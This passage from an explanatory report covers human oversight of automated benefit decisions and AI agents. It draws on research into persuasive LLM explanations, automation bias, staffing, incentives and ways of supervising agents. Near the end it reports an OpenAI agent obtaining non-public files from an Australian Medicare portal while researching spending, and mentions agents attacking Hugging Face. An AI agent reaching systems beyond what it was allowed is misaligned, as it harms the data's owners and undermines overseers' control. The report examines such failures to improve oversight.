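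Marusich and colleagues then tested whether the narratives improved decisions. They asked 320 people to predict someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and most also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive versions may have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

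In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems. The participants could not check the answers themselves, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering. The rates for wrong answers below are derived from other figures in the paper.

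| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | about 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | about 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | about 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | about 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | about 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this only weakly, since both raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. Each percentage in the last column is also based on 100 judgements (25 people judging four wrong answers each), so its standard error is about 5 points. Even the gap between 58% and 47% is only about 1.6 standard errors. Giving both sides looks promising, but a larger study would have to confirm it. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's top two answers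 when it was unsure. People agreed with it less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

Fluent explanations can help people catch errors in some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering LSAT questions saw an AI prediction either alone or with an explanation from a language model. With the explanation, they accepted 89.2% of correct predictions, compared with 62.5% without it, and recovered from 47.5% of wrong ones, compared with 27.5%. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check an explanation against the text, which would fit the argument about the effort of checking. But Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did harm on LSAT questions the AI got wrong, so the type of question can't fully explain the benefit.

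Readers may also judge an explanation by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model depended most on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when its reasoning contained flaws. Greater trust correlated with finding fewer errors, but missing an error could itself make someone more trusting.

If the agency has a language model write the note for reviewers, the note should be short, link each statement to a document, and give the strongest innocent reason for a mismatch alongside the suspicious one. A polished paragraph arguing that the claimant hid a second job would be harder to check, and the reviewer might remember that argument better than the missing paydays.

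### A comprehension test

The agency can't learn from these studies whether its own displays work. In the Map part of the Playbook, NIST suggests documenting whether the organisation has tested that its user interfaces serve their intended purposes. The agency can test each display by showing it to the people who will use it and asking what it means, what it does not mean and what they would do next. It should write down the correct answers beforehand, so that it doesn't accept a plausible but wrong one.

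| Reader | What it means | What it does not mean | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The two income figures disagree | The claimant has lied | Ask for payslips |
| Overseer | One cause is producing far more flags than usual | The reviewers have become careless | Investigate and consider suspending the affected scores |
| Independent tester | The score depends on the address as well as the wages | The model is wrong about everyone who has moved | Compare error rates for people who have and haven't moved |
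| Claimant | The agency is checking a difference | The agency has stopped her money | Send payslips within 21 days |

People should answer in their own words, because multiple-choice options would hint at the right answer. Suppose four of the ten reviewers write that the flag means the claimant is hiding income. The agency might find that they got this idea from the heading "Suspected misreporting" and change the heading to "These figures do not match". It would then repeat the test with a different claim, and if possible with people who haven't seen the earlier version, until the answers match the intended use.

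Someone can learn to repeat the right answer without understanding the display. Phillips and colleagues describe harder tests, in which people predict a system's output for a new case or say how it would change if one input were different. The agency could ask whether the model would still have flagged the claim if the claimant hadn't moved. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) also measures whether readers can find the step where the reasoning goes wrong. The agency could test reviewers by putting another person's wages in a practice claim and checking who notices.

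The agency needs to test the claimant's letter separately, because staff already know how the agency works. It could try the letter on 20 people who receive benefits, including some who read slowly or in a second language. If five of them think their payments have already stopped, the agency should move the sentence about continued payment to the top.

A successful test applies only to the use the agency tested. If the director later wanted to use the reviewers' screen to choose claimants for prosecution, "these figures do not match" would no longer be enough to act on, and the agency would have to design and test a different display.

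## Giving reviewers the skill, time and authority to disagree

A reviewer can understand everything on the screen and still stop a valid claim because they have only 18 minutes for a file that needs 30, or because their manager questions every claim they pay.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The system must let reviewers intervene, and they must have the information to judge its output. They must also be free to override it when they should. Finally, they need "fitting intentions", meaning they want fair decisions and aren't just trying to clear the queue. If an agency meets only three of these conditions, its reviewers may still change nothing.

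### Flawed assumptions about oversight

The EDPS lists assumptions that organisations make about oversight and matches each with a case where the assumption failed. One assumption is that a system will hand over the cases it can't deal with. The benefits model would do this only if the software company had built it to. Otherwise it would give a self-employed claimant a score, as it does everyone else.

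Reviewers also need to know when to step in. Police officers and judges in the Basque Country use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. They reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and sometimes followed them uncritically.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. A role chart would have shown that advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

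The same thing can happen to people who oversee a whole system. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power over how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The EDPS chose these cases because something went wrong, so they can't show how often oversight fails. They are more useful as a list of things to check.

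### Proficiency under MAP 3.4

In subcategory MAP 3.4, NIST asks organisations to define, assess and document how proficient people are with an AI system they use at work. These people are often experts in another field. NIST notes that they rarely help design the system and probably don't need to know machine learning or data science. In settings such as healthcare, where doctors contribute their knowledge of medicine, NIST says the challenge is to use that knowledge rather than to teach users what the system can do.

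This is in tension with another suggestion in the same subcategory, to train users on the system's known limitations. Both suggestions can work if reviewers learn where the model goes wrong, as it does with two payrolls in one month, and leave how it calculates to others.

In a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says that reviewers need at least a general understanding of how an algorithm reaches its results. Without it, they would have to redo the whole assessment to judge how much weight to give the output. The authority also asks whether reviewers know basic statistics. If a decision needs deep knowledge of both the subject and the algorithm, it suggests a team in which subject experts decide the case and colleagues help them assess the algorithm.

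The benefits agency could start its proficiency standard at the break-even point from the earlier cost comparison, releasing 58% of sound claims. Training would cover the known failures. NIST also suggests certifying people to operate a system within defined contexts and telling them what lies outside those limits. The agency could issue separate certificates for employees' and self-employed people's claims.

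However, a short certification test often misjudges reviewers. If passing requires releasing at least 14 of 20 sound practice claims, a reviewer whose long-run rate is 70%, the rate for careful review, would fail 39% of the time by chance. A reviewer with a rate of 50%, who does more harm than good, would pass 6% of the time. With 60 sound claims and a pass mark of 37, each error would happen only about 5% of the time.

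The test also needs improper claims, or reviewers could pass by releasing everything. With 60 claims of each kind, at half an hour a claim, the test would take 60 hours. The agency could spread this over a new reviewer's first two months and have a certified colleague confirm her real decisions in the meantime.

NIST suggests testing under conditions similar to those of deployment, with operators taking part. The agency should therefore run the practice claims with the usual screen, interruptions and time limit. A reviewer who finds the second payroll in a quiet room with an hour to spare may miss it when eleven other claims are waiting.

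The EDPS suggests that training should show people a sample of the system's failures and teach them how to respond to the most common ones. It cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Training should also teach people which kind of mistake to watch for most closely, which in the agency is wrongly stopping a claim.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

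Training has to counter automation bias, the strong tendency to defer to a system's suggestions. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. A specialist's qualification may therefore give little protection against the bias. The EDPS also cites a 2017 paper, based mainly on aviation, in which Cummings argues that time pressure can worsen the bias because people stop looking for evidence against an answer they already have.

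NIST describes a different risk, "selective adherence", in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. It cites *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

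The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They did not defer more to the algorithm either, and this time there was no sign of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' reliance on an algorithm in childcare benefits. If so, awareness can help, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation, and the effect might fade as people forget the scandal.

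These results are consistent with the radiology study. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust advice more because a machine gives it. The radiologists did worse when the advice was wrong, but they might have done just as badly with wrong advice from a respected colleague. The agency has the same practical problem either way, because its reviewers see a flag before they form their own view.

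Reviewers' overall release rate can also fail to reveal selective adherence. Suppose the 400 sound claims that the model flags in a month come equally from two ethnic groups. Reviewers release 75% of the claims from one group and 65% from the other. Their overall release rate is 70%, the same as under careful review, but they wrongly stop 50 claims from the first group and 70 from the second. Neither the model's error rates nor the reviewers' overall release rate would show this difference. The overseer has to compare the reviewers' decisions by group, where the law lets the agency hold the necessary data.

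### Changing the order of work

Having people decide before they see the system's answer can reduce both biases. The EDPS mentions that some clinicians in AI-assisted radiology make their initial judgement this way. The Dutch authority suggests asking reviewers to make several decisions without the algorithm's input and comparing them with its output, and calls this cognitive forcing.

Hiding the model's score from reviewers works less well in the benefits agency than in a hospital, because everyone who opens a claim from the queue already knows that the model flagged it. The Dutch authority's draft proposes mixing in randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume there is something to find.

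Suppose the agency added 80 randomly chosen unflagged claims to the 800 flagged ones. At half an hour each, they would take 40 hours a month to review. The new version of the model misses 100 improper claims among the 9,200 it doesn't flag, so about one of the 80 would be improper. The random claims would keep reviewers alert and give the overseer a rough idea of what the model misses. But for each one, reviewers might ask an innocent claimant for payslips, and the Dutch authority warns that such a request can itself affect someone significantly. The agency could limit this harm by paying these claims while it checks them.

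Interface details may matter too. The Dutch authority notes that a red risk score can suggest fraud where there is none, and that people tend to anchor on what they see first. Even a list sorted alphabetically by city can be unfair, because reviewers who run out of time will check more people in Amsterdam than in Zoetermeer.

Most of these measures are plausible but have little direct evidence, so the agency should try them with some of its reviewers first. If half of those reviewers record a provisional decision before opening the model's note, the agency can compare how many sound claims each half releases.

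### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

Reviewers also have to want to correct the system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined whether people overseeing an AI system would reject discriminatory advice on hiring and lending (Gaudeul et al., 2025, summarised by the EDPS). The study combined experiments on 1,400 professionals with interviews and workshops. Only some participants received AI recommendations, and the researchers used two systems, only one of which they had designed to reduce bias.

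Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair system's recommendations than the unfair one's, so the fairness of the result would depend mostly on which system the organisation had bought. If a discriminatory system recommends rejecting 20 qualified women whom a fair one would accept, and overseers follow 70% of its recommendations, they would reject 14 of those women. The overseers would reduce the harm only because they override 30% of recommendations, whether good or bad, so they would also override 30% of a fair system's good advice.

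The participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. The EDPS takes this as a sign that an organisation's culture can undermine oversight. Experiments can't reproduce years in a job or the prospect of promotion, so employees may favour their employer's interests more strongly in practice.

An agency could respond by buying a fairer system, which this study supports, or by telling reviewers explicitly that fairness takes priority over savings. Telling them is cheap, but they will believe it only if their managers act accordingly.

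### The EDPS checklist

In May 2026, the EDPS turned its paper into a list of questions for EU institutions, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Institutions can use it to assess themselves, but it doesn't show whether they comply with the law. The table groups the checklist's main points by what they give the reviewer, with answers for the benefits agency.

| Need | What the EDPS suggests checking | The benefits agency |
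|---|---|---|
| Authority | The task description explicitly lets people override the system. They can pause all of it over a suspected fault without reprisal. A set procedure settles disagreements. | Reviewers can pay any claim. Only the overseer can suspend the scores. |
| Information | People see a confidence score and plain-language reasons. They can trace each decision to its grounds. Override buttons are easy to reach. | Reviewers see the mismatch and how often flags are right. |
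| Competence | Training includes known failures and automation bias. People sometimes decide without the system. The agency reassesses its oversight procedures when the system changes. | Reviewers have practised on employees' payslips but not on self-employed people's accounts. |
| Working conditions | Each shift has a maximum workload. People do no other work while overseeing. They have recovery time after high-stakes or distressing decisions. | This depends on how many reviewers the agency employs. |

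The EDPS also suggests that more than one person should independently check high-impact decisions, such as withdrawing funds. Stopping a claim would also qualify. The EDPS wants the procedure for disagreements to cover those between two people and those between a person and a system that reports high confidence.

The EDPS warns that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm shouldn't go into production until it is fixed. Careful reviewers release 280 sound claims and 40 improper ones out of 800 flagged, so they overrule the flag 40% of the time. By the EDPS's standard, the agency should arguably withdraw the model.

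The agency's defence is that a flag only selects a claim for checking. A medical screening test can likewise be useful even if many of the people it refers turn out to be healthy. This defence holds only if claimants suffer no harm before a person reviews their files. If the agency suspended payment as soon as the model flagged a claim, half of the suspensions would harm someone who had done nothing wrong, and the EDPS's objection would be right.

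### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025, after a public consultation. The government notice *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025) describes the guidance's examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance. The final text covers manageable workloads, genuine authority to override, and monitoring through measures such as override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), gives time pressure and an unclear system as examples of things that can affect a decision.

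Much of this overlaps with the EDPS checklist, but the Dutch authority gives more attention to what a person can add that the algorithm lacks. In its consultation draft, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, and a human reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. The EDPS is more specific about working conditions, such as quotas and recovery periods.

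The two also differ in purpose. The EDPS does not address when the law requires oversight. The Dutch authority wrote its guidance to help organisations judge when human involvement is substantial enough that a decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on solely automated decisions.

In August 2025 the authority applied this test to the Dutch tax administration, in a letter about more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and other cases for attention. The annexes, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), report that the administration claimed human intervention for over three-quarters of the tools. Nearly 15% had none, and the administration did not know whether the rest had any. The authority told the administration to find out whether the intervention was meaningful wherever it was supposed to exist, and to send a plan by 1 December 2025.

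The authority sets three requirements there. Employees must have all the relevant data, including anything the taxpayer could add, and be able to consider individual circumstances. They must be competent, which includes understanding broadly how the tool produced its result. They must also be able to override the algorithm, and do so when necessary. An adviser in Poland whose manager banned overrides would fail the last requirement, even if his job description allowed them.

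The authority adds that a decision may still count as solely automated if time pressure or an unclear system hinders the employee reviewing it. Understaffing can therefore create legal as well as practical problems.

### How many reviewers the agency needs

The new model produces 800 flags a month, and careful review takes 30 minutes per flag, or 400 hours in total. A full-time employee works 150 hours a month, of which perhaps 120 remain for reviewing after training, leave and meetings. Dividing 400 by 120 gives 3.3, so the agency needs four reviewers.

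| Reviewers | Hours available | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 18 |
| 3 | 360 | 27 |
| 4 | 480 | 36 |

Four reviewers have less spare time than it seems. If one is ill for a month, the other three have 27 minutes for each claim.

Employing two reviewers instead of four would save 240 hours a month, or $14,400 at $60 an hour. Stopping a sound claim costs $2,000, so the saving disappears if the rushed reviewers stop eight more sound claims a month, only 2% of those they see.

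Some claims also need much more time than the average. Suppose 600 of the claims are simple and take 20 minutes each, while 200 are difficult and take an hour. The total is still 400 hours. If reviewers have 18 minutes for every claim, they are two minutes short on each simple claim and 42 minutes short on each difficult one. Claimants with unusual circumstances, such as several employers or irregular pay, are the most likely to suffer, and the model is also more likely to be wrong about them.

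The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift. For six hours of reviewing a day, the obvious limit is 12 claims, but 12 difficult claims would take 12 hours. The agency should therefore set the limit in hours and let the number of claims vary. It also has to make clear that the limit is not a target, because a manager can easily treat a maximum of 12 claims as the expected number and question a reviewer who completes only nine.

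The 30 minutes is an estimate. The Dutch authority says there is no ideal amount of time, because the time needed depends on the decision. The agency can time reviewers during certification, when it knows the correct answers, and allow as much time as the successful ones needed.

Independent second reviews would require more staff. Careful reviewers stop 480 claims a month, of which 360 are improper and 120 are sound. If a second person reviewed each of these and the agency paid the claim whenever the two disagreed, the work would take another 240 hours, or 640 in all, and require six reviewers. The extra time would cost $14,400, and improper payments would rise by $36,000 if the second reviewer also released 10% of the improper claims. The second review would pay for itself if it led the agency to pay 26 of the 120 sound claims. This is realistic if the second reviewer doesn't know that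 the first one stopped the claim, but much less so if she is only countersigning.

The agency now spreads its flags across ten reviewers who also do other work. The EDPS would prefer that people do nothing else while overseeing, which suggests giving all the flags to four of them. But it also recommends rotating people between tasks so they don't become habituated. The agency could do both by certifying all ten and having four review flags each month while the rest do other work.

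If it can afford only two reviewers, it should send them fewer claims. In 240 hours, they can spend half an hour on each of 480 claims. Paying the other 320 without review would let some improper claims through but would not wrongly leave anyone without rent money.

### Targets that discourage disagreement

Time and authority achieve little if reviewers suffer for using them. The EDPS reports that many employees working on Robodebt could in theory override the system but processed debt notices without proper review, partly because their performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

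A limit on overrides would have a similar effect in the benefits agency. Suppose the director worries that reviewers are too lenient and tells them to release no more than 10% of flags. They can release only 80 of the 800 flagged claims. Even if all 80 are sound, they still have to stop the other 320 sound claims, as many as under weak review. A minimum would be no better, because reviewers who were short of releases at the end of the month would start paying improper claims to reach it.

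The EDPS and the Dutch authority nevertheless suggest monitoring how often people override a system. This is sensible as long as the figure is treated as a reason to investigate, because the rate alone doesn't explain why people follow the system. An external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this might reflect justified trust, but that it also raises doubts about whether the officers were exercising their own judgement.

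Uneven blame is probably the more common problem, and it can arise without any formal target. If a reviewer pays an improper claim and the agency later discovers it, the file shows that she approved it, but if she stops a valid claim, the agency may learn of the mistake only if the claimant appeals.

Suppose the agency discovers every improper payment, but only a quarter of claimants appeal against a wrongful stop, and the reviewer is equally embarrassed by each mistake that comes to light. If a claim has probability *p* of being improper, her risk of blame is *p* if she pays it and 0.25 × (1 − *p*) if she stops it. Stopping is therefore safer for her whenever *p* is above 20%. Given the agency's costs, however, she should stop a claim only when *p* is above 67%. Even if she is honest and skilled, she can stop hundreds of claims that the agency would want her to pay.

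The agency can correct this by looking equally hard for both mistakes. If the overseer rechecks a random sample of stopped claims, reviewers will hear about wrongful stops even when the claimant never appeals. Performance reviews should count a wrongful stop as twice as serious as an improper payment, in line with the agency's costs. Paying a claim and stopping it also have to take the same amount of paperwork. If paying requires a written justification and stopping takes one click, a busy reviewer will stop more claims.

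### Protecting people who disagree

The Dutch authority warns in its consultation draft that people may hesitate to go against an algorithm if their organisation is strongly hierarchical or punishes mistakes harshly. The EDPS recommends analysing the root cause of a failure before blaming the operator. It wants operators to be able to stop the whole system if they suspect a fault, "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences".

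Under the agency's role map, only the overseer can suspend the scores. The agency could give reviewers some of this power by letting any of them block the stopping of similar claims, such as all those from one employer, for 24 hours so that the overseer can look at the pattern first. A false alarm would delay a few decisions by a day. If reviewers had to convince their team leader first, some wouldn't bother.

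The agency needs a rule that protects reviewers' judgement but not carelessness, such as paying 40 claims without opening the files. The reasons that reviewers already record make it possible to tell the two apart. The agency could promise that nobody will face discipline or a worse appraisal for a decision that was reasonable on the evidence in the file at the time, even if it later proves wrong. Someone other than the reviewer's manager should apply the rule, since the reviewer may have disagreed with that manager.

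Suppose a reviewer asks for payslips, finds that they explain the mismatch and pays the claim, and the agency learns six months later that the payslips were forged. Under the rule, her decision would still count as good. The agency would look for ways reviewers could detect forged payslips and add the case to the training set.

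## Dividing responsibility when AI agents act

The benefits model gives each claim one score, and no payment stops until a reviewer acts on that score. An AI agent can act without waiting for a reviewer. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

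Suppose the agency buys AI agents to do the clerical work on its 10,000 monthly claims. An agent takes about 15 actions per claim to open the file, collect wage records, ask for missing documents, update the claimant's details and write to her. Reviewers still decide whether to stop the flagged claims.

When AI agents act, harm can now begin before a person reviews anything. For example, an agent reformats a claimant's address from "Flat 2, 14 Mill Road" to "14 Mill Road, Flat 2". The benefits model treats the edit as a recent move and raises the claim's score enough to send the claim to a human reviewer. The reviewer sees a flag and a change of address, but not the edit that caused them.

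One person may also have to supervise many agents at once, and several organisations may each control part of what an agent does.

### Approval load

The most cautious arrangement is to have a person approve every action. But if 20 agents each make 30 requests an hour, a single approver receives 600 an hour and has 6 seconds for each. In that time, the approver can read "Update address?" but can't open the file and find out whether the claimant has moved.

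If a proper check takes one minute, one person can keep up with two agents, and the agency needs ten approvers on duty. At 15 actions per claim, 10,000 claims a month produce 150,000 requests, which take 2,500 hours to check. Staff could read half of the claims themselves in that time. An agency that employs only one approver saves this time by skipping most of the checks.

It can instead ask for approval less often. The table assumes that each agent handles two claims an hour and that one action in 50 is on a list of consequential ones.

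| Arrangement | Decisions an hour for one person | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 600 | 6 seconds |
| Approve a plan for each claim | 40 | 90 seconds |
| Approve only listed actions | 12 | 5 minutes |
| Monitor, with power to stop | None until something looks wrong | As long as the fault allows |

### Four ways to supervise an agent

Someone who approves **every action** needs to know what the action does and enough about the case to judge whether it is right. This can work for a few serious steps. But with 600 requests an hour, nearly all of them harmless, the approver soon learns that clicking "yes" is almost always correct, and automation bias leads her to stop checking carefully. She also sees each request separately, so she can't tell that the agents have edited 2,000 other addresses that week.

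Anyone who approves an AI agent's plan needs to know what it leaves open. In a benefits case, "Obtain March payslips and correct the record" sounds reasonable, but the agent might write to the claimant's employer, who would then learn about the claim. The approver also agrees before the agent has found anything, so the plan may no longer fit as the work proceeds. The plan should therefore list whom the agent may contact and which records it may change, and any departure should need fresh approval. The software has to block departures until they are approved, because an approver who has moved on to the next claim won't notice them.

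For **listed actions**, such as changing bank details, contacting an employer or closing a claim, the approver has time to look at the evidence. She needs to know how the action would affect the claimant and whether anyone could undo it. But whoever wrote the list has already made the most important judgement by choosing what to include, and few people would have included address formatting. An agent can also cause the same harm as a listed action without taking that action. If it leaves a claim untouched until a deadline passes, the claimant loses her money just as if the agent had closed the claim. Someone has to be responsible for the list and revise it after each mistake, and the overseer is the obvious choice because she has the pooled figures.

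A person who **monitors** the agents has to know what normal activity looks like, how to stop it and what a sudden stop would leave unfinished. If an agent has closed an old claim but not yet opened its replacement, stopping it leaves the claimant with no open claim. The 20 agents can take another 100 actions in the ten minutes it might take to notice a fault and stop them all, and 37,200 if nobody is on duty from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday. People are also bad at watching for rare faults, which was Rafaela Vasquez's job in the Uber test car.

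The agency could reasonably combine the last two by requiring approval for listed actions, monitoring everything else, and running agents only while someone is on duty to stop them. Requiring approval for every action makes sense for the first few days, while the agency is still learning what belongs on the list.

### What users do in practice

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

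Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary.

That is plausible, but the rates don't show whether users intervened in time or what they missed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of these interruptions necessarily involved danger. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would require more interruptions anyway.

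People were less involved in more complex work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses are useful, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. For example, an agent that treats an address edit as routine has no reason to ask about it.

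About 0.8% of the actions Anthropic studied appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about five of the agency's 600 actions an hour would be irreversible, and an approver could spend 12 minutes on each. The agency's rate is probably higher, because nearly half of the actions in the study were software engineering, where programmers can often test or undo a change. The agency can't unsend a letter to an employer.

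Anthropic uses these findings to argue against requiring people to approve every action. It thinks such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. The six-second approval supports the first point. But Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules. An agency can also say its staff are "able to intervene" as easily as it can say a human reviews every claim. An agency that relies on monitoring should have to show how quickly its staff notice a fault and stop it.

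### Guidance from Singapore and NIST

Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed it as guidance for organisations, building on a general AI framework from 2020, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* (2026) describes the framework as a best-practice guide.

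Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists its four steps:

1. Assess the risks and set limits on the agent's powers.
2. Ensure human accountability at critical points.
3. Apply technical controls throughout the agent's life.
4. Promote responsible use through transparency and training.

The second step is closest to approving listed actions, and it likewise requires the organisation to decide which points are critical. The order of the steps helps, because if the agency first decided that agents may never change bank details, nobody would have to approve such changes.

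Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Mode AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the framework is also for organisations that use other companies' agents. The agency therefore couldn't leave these steps to its supplier. IMDA also warns that people may over-trust a system that has been reliable in the past, according to Fintech News Singapore. The rise in automatic approval among Claude Code's users could reflect over-trust, or their trust could be justified, and Anthropic's figures can't show which.

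NIST's work on agents focuses instead on helping them work securely on behalf of their users and alongside other systems. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme for this purpose in early 2026, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three areas of work as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST also set deadlines of 9 March for comments on securing agents and 2 April for comments on a concept paper about identity, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports.

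GOVERN 3.2 remains NIST's most relevant text for an organisation assigning roles, because none of these areas covers who should approve an agent's actions or answer for them. The work on identity could still help. If all 20 agents shared one account, the log would show that an address had changed, but not which agent changed it or who had set that agent's task.

### When several organisations control the agent

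Suppose the agents start writing to the wrong employers. The model's developer sees the requests that reach its model and can cut off access to it. The software company that built the agent can read the agent's steps and change its instructions. The agency sees the letters and can block the agents from its claim files. The payroll service that the agents search sees only queries from the agency's account, which it can block. Each of the four can stop part of the process, but none of them sees all of it, and each may expect another to act.

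For every kind of action an agent can take, the agency can ask who allowed it, who can see that it happened, who can stop it and who would tell the people affected. The answers belong in its role map and its contracts. The question of who would tell the people affected is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can affect an organisation that has no contract with anyone in the chain.

### The Medicare portal

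In June 2026, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which took over the work of the department that ran Robodebt, operates the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running an experimental model without its full safeguards for internal training and evaluation, and that the company found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

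Someone approving plans would have had little reason to refuse a request to look up health spending, because the harm came from how the agent carried out the task.

The Australian government later tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened. All dates are in Australian time, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent obtained the files.

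| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent obtains the files | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm the problem and take the portal offline | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 4 |

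For about the first 54 days, nobody could have reported the incident because OpenAI hadn't noticed it. OpenAI found it only when it searched through old training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a US technology company, in July. Better monitoring might have shortened that period. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the incident but had not told the Australian government.

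Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he gives another reason, which is that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

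Both reasons would make sense to an engineer investigating a fault, so the investigators shouldn't be the only people who decide when to notify. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon told the hearing "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said that OpenAI now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident, and that it had told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours.

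A company's disclosure policy can also set no deadline for the most serious cases. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers public reports of models behaving in unintended ways. The company aims to publish reports on simple cases within six business days and on those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those that may require telling a third party, have no fixed timetable. It is reasonable to take time to investigate before reporting publicly, but an organisation needs to hear much sooner if an agent has taken its files.

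Australia may make such notices compulsory. The government has ordered a rapid review that covers AI companies' reporting duties, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

### Who notifies, and by when

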